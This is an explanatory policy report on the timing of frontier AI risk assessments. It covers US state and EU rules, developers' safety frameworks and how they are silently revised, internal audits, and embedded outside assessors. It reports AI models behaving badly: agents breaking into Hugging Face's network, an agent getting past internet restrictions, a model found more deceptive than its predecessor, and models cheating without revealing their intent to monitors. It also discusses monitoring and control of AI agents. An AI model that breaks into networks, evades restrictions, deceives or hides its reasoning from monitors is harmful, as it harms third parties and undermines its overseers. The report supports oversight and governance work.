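Suppose that on 3 July the company discovers that the model has broken into another firm's network during internal use. The EU report is due by 8 July. If the incident also meets the states' definitions, reports are due to New York and Illinois by 6 July and to California by 18 July. The simplest policy is to report everywhere by the shortest deadline and send corrections later, which California expressly allows.

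### Minimum standards or the company's own plan

The state laws mostly hold companies to their own plans. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for those plans. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but a developer could describe a weak approach and still comply.

This can discourage precise promises. A developer that promises to test every checkpoint within seven days breaks the law if it takes eight, while a promise to test "at appropriate times" is very hard to enforce. The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so the fine alone may not change much. But a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could harm it more than the fine.

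There are reasonable arguments for this approach. Tests go out of date quickly, so a law that named particular tests in 2025 might have locked in methods that were already inadequate for the latest models. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and criticise vague policies. But legislators could have set minimum requirements for timing without choosing the tests, for example by requiring an assessment before extensive internal use.

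The audit required by Illinois improves on self-reporting but does not solve this problem. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documents the developer writes itself to independent verification. An auditor who checks compliance can confirm that a company kept its promises, and did so on time, but a company that promised little can pass the audit with a poor risk assessment.

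The EU Code comes closer to a minimum standard because it sets a floor for the quality of the process. Signatories must use state-of-the-art tests, usually involve independent evaluators, and stop development, release or use if they judge the risk unacceptable. Each signatory still sets its own limit on acceptable risk, although it has to justify that limit to the AI Office.

### Whether the EU rules cover internal use

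SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. Delaney and colleagues consider the EU's coverage less clear because the AI Act doesn't specify whether it applies to internal use.

The Code offers good evidence that the rules cover internal use. It defines "use" to include use by the company itself, and the promise to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable applies to development and use as well as release. METR's template also cites Commission guidelines under which a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its large pretraining run, and later versions that the company develops from that run count as the same model. A version without safeguards that only staff can use would therefore fall under the rules if the company has released another version from the same run.

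The gap is widest for a model that a company never intends to release, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". The Code's clearest deadlines for full assessments and reports depend on putting a model on the market, and the six-monthly update applies only to models already on the market. If such a model came from its own pretraining run, its developer could argue that it did not have to give the AI Office a model report, even if its staff used the model widely.

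Even when a report is due, it can contain little about internal use. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what companies must disclose about internal deployments. A signatory to the Code has to describe how it has used a model, including to develop other models, but could do so in a paragraph. Because the EU rules don't clearly set a date for a full assessment before staff get wide access, a developer that wants its schedule to cover internal use properly should set its own.

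## What developers have promised and what they have done

The state laws mostly hold developers to the plans in their safety frameworks, so the dates in those plans matter. Twelve developers have published a framework, and several have since replaced theirs.

### Current timing rules

The table lists the latest framework from each of five developers and the main rule in it that affects when an assessment happens. The version dates come from a collection compiled for *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change. In the last column, "EU update" means the EU Code's six-monthly update.

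| Developer | Latest framework | Main rule on timing | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Publish an analysis on releasing a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model adds significant risk | Risk report every three to six months, plus the EU update |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Reassess after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | EU update |
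| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Have strong evidence that safeguards work before releasing a model above the high-risk threshold | None from the EU Code, which Meta has not signed |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025, with stage reviews described in November 2026 | Complete a safety review before internal use and another before release | EU update |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, June 2026 | Judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable | EU update |

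Anthropic's policy is precise about publication dates, but it doesn't require an assessment at any set point before training, during training or before internal use. A senior official must approve relevant development and deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments, but the policy doesn't limit how old those assessments may be.

In practice Anthropic does more than this, as the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview showed. When a risk report describes a safeguard, the policy commits Anthropic to follow it or report noteworthy deviations, usually in the next risk report. Anthropic could therefore stop reviewing models before internal use without breaking the policy, but it would probably have to disclose the change.

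OpenAI holds its stage reviews when a model reaches certain points in its development, rather than at fixed dates. During training and again before deployment, it also measures how reliably monitors can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that cheats without writing down its intention would score lower, so OpenAI could treat a falling score as a warning that its monitors were about to become less useful.

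Google DeepMind's rule covers a model that improves substantially after its first assessment. But the company has to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "material", and it can only notice an increase in performance if it keeps testing. The rule also doesn't cover changes outside the model, such as a larger number of users, although the Code's broader triggers do in Europe.

Meta and xAI have both replaced simple rules for deciding whether to release a model. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a model above its high-risk threshold, while the second allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Before a launch, Meta now also has to show that the safeguards would withstand determined attackers.

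In December 2025, xAI's policy required a model to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, before it could be deployed. The June 2026 version of the policy replaced this limit with a general judgement about each risk, plus a safety margin. The old limit was very lenient, but outsiders could understand it, and xAI had to run the test to know whether a model met it.

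### Anthropic's move from testing dates to reporting dates

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval for evaluations. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months.

The three days matter less than why Anthropic extended the interval. It had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. The same review gives some support for this, as some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as giving it several attempts or letting it reason step by step. This is evidence that frequent assessments can become shallow, but Anthropic could still have kept quick tests every three months.

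Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the interval from a deadline for assessing models to a deadline for publishing a risk report. Zhu notes that Anthropic announced the new reporting interval but never mentioned that it had dropped the trigger of a fourfold rise in effective compute.

The difference matters most for a model that stays inside the company. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report in mid-August and a month later finishes an internal model with five times the effective compute of its predecessor. The 2025 policy would have required a comprehensive assessment. Under the current policy, the next report might not appear until mid-February, and it could leave the model out if the model didn't meet the policy's conditions for covering internal models.

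On the other hand, the old policy didn't require regular public reports on internal models. GovAI welcomed their inclusion in the new policy and observed that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if it paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. That may justify dropping a promise to pause, but it doesn't explain dropping a testing trigger, because a company can test its models whatever its rivals do. A better reason for dropping the trigger would have been that effective compute was becoming a less reliable measure of ability.

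GovAI worried most about the loss of the pause commitment, which it thought made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. The date of an assessment matters less when no result obliges the company to stop. But GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy allowed an exception if competitors fell short of its standards. On balance, GovAI preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it might not keep.

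Anthropic also raised one of its thresholds as its models approached it. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. The new policy only recommends that the industry make a similar argument.

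Anthropic published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold, so the company was not simply avoiding the work. But a threshold gives little warning if a developer can raise it when a model gets close to it.

The company revised the policy four more times by 8 July. The April version clarifies that Anthropic may pause work even when the policy doesn't require it, and the May version refines the rules for reports on individual models. The July version lets a risk report describe the company's models and activities as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic explained that it wanted the reports to be thorough and to stay useful for several months, which is difficult if staff have to add last-minute changes.

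### Whether the risk reports came on time

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had published two regular risk reports under the new policy and several reports that do not count towards the interval.

| Document | Published | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot risk report | 2025 | Evidence mostly up to 20 August 2025 |
| Sabotage risk report | 10 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| First regular risk report | Late February 2026 | Anthropic's models at the time |
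| Misalignment risk report | 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Second regular risk report | 14 August 2026 | Models and activities up to 15 July |
| Third regular risk report | Due by 14 February 2027 | To be set by Anthropic, at most 30 days before publication |

Anthropic published its *2025 pilot risk report* before it had promised an interval between reports. Its February 2026 report was the first under version 3.0, so it can't have appeared before 24 February. The second followed about five and a half months later, late in the permitted period. Anthropic has therefore kept its promise so far, but over only one interval.

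Anthropic also used the whole 30-day allowance it had introduced in July for the August report. If the next report comes out on the last permitted day, the description that readers rely on will by then be seven months old. If capabilities double every four months, they would grow about 3.4-fold in that time. The additional reports on individual models are supposed to cover such changes, but for internal models Anthropic's own judgement determines when the reporting period begins.

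A report published on time can also be wrong. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the second report raised two of the company's four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". It raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", and it corrected the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons because Anthropic had since discovered that filters had been off for contractors for eleven months. The February rating had stood for nearly six months before the public learned of the mistake.

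Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best tests could no longer distinguish between strong models.

The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3.0 had broken promises on which people had based important decisions. After Anthropic's second risk report, he admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the value of regular publication. He said Anthropic had disclosed alarming facts when it did not have to, though he assumed that it was not leaving out the worst.

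Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic has activated part of the policy. If that means a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, significant redactions to the next risk report will require a full outside review of it. METR estimated in October that progress at the company had become 1.9 times as fast, which was already close to the doubling that the threshold describes, although the two measures are not identical.

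### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI decided in August 2026 to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and involve outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that most of the document dates from December 2023 and, in OpenAI's view, no longer fits the systems the company is building. In July, OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, which owned the framework.

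On 1 September, OpenAI used the existing framework to classify Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of hacking ability. The new version of the framework had apparently not appeared by the end of November.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the laws in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but three months later it decided to replace the Preparedness Framework.

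OpenAI paused training and extended its monitoring before rewriting its framework, which is better than changing the paperwork first. But an outsider who wants to know when OpenAI must next assess a model has to combine the old framework with several newer announcements. The Next Web remarked that, until the rewritten framework appears, the only number anyone can hold OpenAI to is the 20% of extra computing power that monitoring uses. That is a little harsh, because OpenAI also set a 30-minute limit for dealing with the most serious alerts, but neither number sets a date for a risk assessment.

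### How developers disclose changes to their rules

Anyone who judges a developer against its framework needs to know which version applied and what has changed since. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Six of the 12 have since published new versions, so a score for how often a developer must run evaluations may be based on a rule that no longer exists, such as Anthropic's fourfold trigger.

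Zhu measured how much of this change developers disclose. Zhu split the frameworks into individual commitments and traced each one across 12 pairs of consecutive versions, producing 710 entries. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result.

For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone would learn by reading only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The developer announced the change if its account revealed that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It partly announced the change if it named the commitment or the general subject but not the direction or substance. Otherwise the change was silent. This gives two rates:

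strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

For eight of the pairs, the developer published an account of its revisions. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The unannounced share is therefore 64% under the strict measure, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, and 30% under the lenient measure, which does not. The other four pairs are all from xAI, which published no such account.

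Changes to triggers and thresholds followed a similar pattern. Developers left 18% of them out of their accounts, and for another 42% they mentioned the subject without explaining the change. Readers could usually tell that a rule had changed, but often had to compare the two texts to learn how.

Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the interval had doubled. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research had included a numerical example, progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. The company removed it while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The Korean company Naver was more open about dropping its goal of evaluating systems every quarter, or sooner if performance had risen sixfold. Its press release explained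 that other criteria were replacing the performance test.

Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls to 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. Google DeepMind's latest revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

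On the strict measure, developers failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure the figures were 33% and 30%, which is not a meaningful difference. So developers were about equally likely to omit either kind of change entirely, but more likely to describe weakenings vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to mislead. The people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe the new features they worked on.

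The method has weaknesses. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, while Zhu wrote the rules and settled disputes. No other person coded the changes independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but much less well on whether a developer had announced it fully or partly. Counting each section as one unit, instead of each commitment, also lowers the strict rate to 49%. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broader finding that a company's summary often isn't enough to track its promises.

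A marked-up copy that shows every edit solves much of the problem. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu traced the changes from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found all five material changes in the marked-up copy, but Anthropic fully announced only three in its written summaries. One of the other two concerned which internal models a risk report must cover.

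Even then, a reader has to work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken a rule. Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the rule. California calls for a justification and the EU Code for a changelog, but a general description can satisfy either.

Some companies have also changed documents without giving them a new version number. Zhu found nine such cases, most of them trivial. But one change to Meta's first framework excluded models that merely match the most advanced ones, so a reader with the earlier file would still expect Meta to assess them.

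### Whether the frameworks imply too much confidence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, argues that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A plan to continue development until a test reaches a set level works only if the developer knows which abilities are dangerous, can measure them in time and will have safeguards ready. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the company can follow its plan and still continue past the point where development is safe.

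OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had used that mistaken estimate to decide how closely to watch the model, and had not skipped a scheduled check.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI means accepting a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though he concedes that developers can't reduce it to zero.

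In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for future systems, and thinks the company's efforts to stay at the frontier push others to go faster. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he describes a similar dispute between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. One of Calvin's reasons for doubting the company was the loss of its unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos.

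That delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It does less to answer MIRI's objection, which also applies to companies with good intentions, because a company's willingness to hold back a model when it sees a problem helps little if it doesn't see the problem until it is too late.

Anthropic claims less knowledge in its current policy than in its earlier ones. It acknowledges that it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough, so it asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. This avoids the false precision that MIRI's criticism would apply to, but makes the policy harder to enforce, because an outsider can more easily check whether a company ran a test after a fourfold rise in effective compute than whether its argument was strong.

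If MIRI is right, testing more often would help only a little, and developers would have to hold back models whose dangers they could not measure. If Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that the model is safe. If all its competitors have strong safeguards, it promises to delay until it can match them. Otherwise, it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

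## Checking that assessments happen on time and affect decisions

A developer can keep its published promises and still assess a model too late to affect the decision about it. To detect this, someone has to compare the assessment with records kept for other reasons, such as the log of when staff first got access to the model. The people who write risk reports usually don't control those logs, so the logs are better evidence than the date on the report.

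### How a schedule fails

The simplest failure is an assessment that comes after the decision. If a company opens a model to all its staff on 3 March and a manager signs the risk assessment on 10 March, anyone with the access log can see the problem, but outsiders usually see only publication dates. Anthropic completed its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use began, but published its assessment of the model's misalignment risk six weeks after that use began. Developers could make the order of events clear by stating in each report when testing finished, when a manager approved the conclusions and when the decision took effect.

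Finishing an assessment early doesn't help if the results are for a different model. An auditor should be suspicious if the version in the test record doesn't match the version in use, or if identical scores appear in two reports. A company can give each set of weights a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that changes if any weight changes. The fingerprint doesn't change when the model gets new tools or longer sessions, so the test record has to list those too. Reusing an old result is sometimes reasonable, but someone should write down why it still holds before anyone relies on it.

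If staff don't report an event that should trigger a risk assessment, the assessment records will have no entry for it. An auditor can instead start from other records, such as changes to models' permissions, and look for the assessment that each change should have prompted. If she picks 60 changes at random and finds an assessment for every one, she can be about 95% confident that staff missed fewer than 5% of all such changes.

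This works only for events that somebody noticed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible, The Decoder reported. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An auditor should therefore also ask how long recent incidents went undetected.

A company that knows when inspectors are coming can make its practices look better than usual. Inspectors might notice that staff closed unusually many alerts the week before, or that a monitor covered 99% of sessions during the visit and 90% a month later. Some preparation is innocent, since staff have to gather documents for any visit. To see how the company normally operates, inspectors can choose which weeks' records to examine, including some from before the company knew the date.

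An assessment can also arrive on time, describe the right model and still have no effect on decisions. The clearest sign is a recommendation that appears in two consecutive reports with no owner and no deadline. An unchanged decision is weaker evidence, because a good result often gives no reason to change the plan, but a long run of approvals is more worrying. If one model in ten ought to fail, the chance that 20 in a row would pass is 0.9^20, or about 12%. A company that has never delayed anything may have been lucky, or its managers may be ignoring the results.

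### A result that stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI's managers shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests reportedly found it more deceptive than its predecessor. The results came early enough to change the release decision.

The case doesn't show that OpenAI's schedule works in general. It isn't clear whether the model crossed a limit that OpenAI had set in advance or managers decided to hold it back after seeing the results. A preset limit would make the next decision easier to predict. OpenAI had also just paused training after an agent got past its internet restrictions, so its managers may have been unusually cautious that month. And a developer that cancels a release still has to decide whether its staff may use the model.

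### What internal auditors can check

An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers whose work it examines. Banks and listed companies routinely have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI developer could set one up. The paper found little evidence that existing outside checks covered how developers govern themselves, as opposed to particular models or security certificates.

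Governance audits bear most directly on timing. Auditors can check whether each release passed through the required reviews, whether anyone overrode a decision, and whether a model went into use without its safety sign-off. These audits rely mostly on interviews and documents, so they cost little and cause little disruption. But a company's paperwork can be in order while its controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented procedures for handling risks but left known security flaws unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

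They therefore want auditors to test live systems and models as well. For a late assessment, auditors might check whether the access log is complete and whether the tests could have detected the danger. They also need incident records and frank conversations with staff. Without these, auditors can confirm that a rule requires a reassessment within 14 days, but not that anybody follows it. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

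Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance and stable systems, but findings about models go out of date much sooner. For an unexpected problem, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. They can also automate some checks to run continuously, though somebody has to check the software. Checking dates is well suited to automation, since a program could compare the access log with the assessment log every night and alert the auditors to any model in use without a valid assessment.

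Auditors can also check that the problems they find are fixed. In one hypothetical example from the paper, a company deletes conversation records before anyone can use them to investigate an incident. The audit report lists the finding with a risk rating, a recommendation, management's response, a deadline and a named owner. The auditors close the finding only after they have evidence of the fix, and the board can see which fixes are overdue.

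Outsiders may still feel that the company is checking its own work. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists, so the company can keep its most sensitive material in-house. Yearly outside audits, like the one Illinois will require, are too infrequent to catch most late assessments before the company makes its decision.

### Who should be able to stop the work

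Auditors shouldn't decide whether a training run or release goes ahead, because they would later have to audit their own decision. It is better for every approval to expire on a set date. If the new assessment isn't ready by then, the next step doesn't start, and nobody has to persuade the launch team to wait. Someone still needs the authority to enforce the expiry dates, and someone more senior has to decide on exceptions. The table shows one way to divide that authority.

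| Assessment that is late | What stops | Who can stop it | Who can allow an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a training run | The start of the run | Head of safety | Board's safety committee |
| During a training run | Further training, once staff have saved a checkpoint | Engineer on duty | Head of safety for 48 hours, then the committee |
| Before internal use | Access for anyone except testers | Head of safety | Board's safety committee |
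| Before release | The launch | Head of safety | Board's safety committee |
| Regular reassessment | New users, tools and permissions | Head of safety | Board's safety committee |

The 48 hours are there because pausing a run is expensive. If a run uses $2 million of computing power a day, a week's pause could cost $14 million, although the saved checkpoint preserves the training already done. A short extension is reasonable if the assessors are merely behind and recent tests look normal, but not if the assessment is late because they have found something they can't explain.

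Whoever allows an exception to the deadline should have to give written reasons, and the auditors should count the exceptions. If the committee grants one before every launch, the deadline has no effect.

Charnock and colleagues recommend making a senior safety employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for the company's response to outside assessors' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. They warn that a single employee may play down awkward findings or lack the authority to act on them. The assessors can raise concerns under this plan but can't halt anything, so a developer following it still needs its own rule for stopping.

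### When outside assessors should come

Most outside testers have worked through a remote connection to a model. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. They can read internal records, question staff and test the systems in actual use. Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to time these assessments.

Ad hoc visits happen when the developer and the assessors agree that one would be useful. They are easy to arrange and good for trying out a new kind of assessment. But there may be long gaps between them, and a developer may be more willing to invite assessors when it expects favorable results.

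If assessors visit periodically, say every three months, nobody has to decide whether another visit is due. Assessors can check whether the company has fixed the problems they found last time, and both sides can reuse their security and access arrangements. The drawbacks are the recurring cost, the company's chance to prepare for each visit, and the risk that an important change comes just after the assessors leave.

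Event-based visits bring in assessors when the risk has changed, for example after a serious incident or a large gain in a model's abilities. This makes good use of scarce experts, because they can limit their work to what has changed. However, many of these events are visible only inside the company, so if staff don't report one to their managers, the outside assessors probably won't hear of it either. And when the event is an incident, the harm may already have happened.

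Unannounced visits let assessors see the company on an ordinary day. Nuclear safeguards inspectors and inspectors of food and drug factories use them. An AI developer would have to vet the assessors beforehand, find staff to help them at short notice and perhaps interrupt a large training run. Surprise also adds little when what they are inspecting would be hard to fake.

Random visits are much better at catching lasting neglect than brief lapses. If assessors make k one-day visits at random times in a year, the chance that at least one falls within a lapse of w weeks is about

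1 − (1 − w/52)^k

With four visits, assessors have a 68% chance of catching a 13-week lapse but only a 15% chance of catching a two-week lapse. A company that switched off its monitors for two weeks before a launch would probably not be caught unless the assessors also examined old records.

In continuous assessment, the assessors stay at the company, so they can see changes as they happen, learn how its systems work and check months later that a fix still holds. After an incident, they can start work without negotiating a new contract. But both sides have to commit staff permanently, and the company has to protect its secrets from people who are always there. Assessors may also grow too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest having the assessors' colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings from time to time.

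### The case for a permanent presence

Charnock and colleagues think the pace of AI progress already justifies continuous assessment. Developers keep changing their models, permissions and monitoring, so the findings of any single visit soon go out of date. They also want assessors to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including their evidence, doubts and any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the assessors would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others.

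Separate outside reviews can take more than two months. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 after 30 days, but its reviews of two sections of the August risk report came out after 67 and 83 days. When the last one appeared on 5 November, the report's description of Anthropic's models was 113 days old. Anthropic may have seen the comments before publication, and assessors who already knew the company's systems could probably have finished sooner.

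Other industries have had resident inspectors for years. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Under a stricter rule, American slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals for food unless a federal inspector is present.

These inspectors have legal authority, while an AI assessor works under a contract that the developer can decline to renew. Some senior bank examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues would consider similar limits for AI assessors, but few people have the skills, and strict rules would make them even harder to recruit.

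Money may be less of an obstacle than staffing. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That month it also disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Still, a developer has good reason to prefer that assessors examine its secrets on its own machines, which is one of the main arguments for having assessors on site.

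### What the two pilots covered

In the first pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. This was a one-off visit, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Anthropic fixed one serious fault within a day of hearing about it. But METR's public report describes no formal process for raising a concern if Anthropic refused to act, and mentions no test of whether staff dealt with the monitors' alerts in time.

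The second pilot, at OpenAI in July and August, followed the Hugging Face incident. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on site, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They had planned to spend two, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so that they could ask about its data and fill gaps. They had to review about 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries, and they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run.

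The investigators also couldn't examine OpenAI's infrastructure data directly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of the scope and terms. The investigators disclosed these limits, which helps readers judge the findings.

The pilots showed that developers can give outsiders access and that outsiders can learn something useful within weeks. Neither pilot was designed to check whether the company had assessed its models on time. Assessors would need the access logs, assessment records and decision records to check that, and enough time to compare them over several months.

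### The promises to host assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to host outside assessors. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent assessors access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing their companies to anything.

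There has been some progress since. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour by its internal agents. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its internal systems. The October work went beyond the summer's incident investigation, but like the March pilot, it had a fixed length and covered one system.

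METR's 11-week study of the pace of research at Anthropic went much deeper than the March pilot, but Anthropic redacted key evidence. Amodei's proposed rules would forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but would let the company remove commercially sensitive information, which could include almost anything about how fast an AI developer's research is going.

Neither the October exercise nor the 11-week study proves that a permanent team is in place. Better evidence would be a named group of assessors, a start date, published terms and a first regular report. If the companies followed the quarterly schedule that Charnock and colleagues recommend, starting from the September promises, that report would be due in December 2026.
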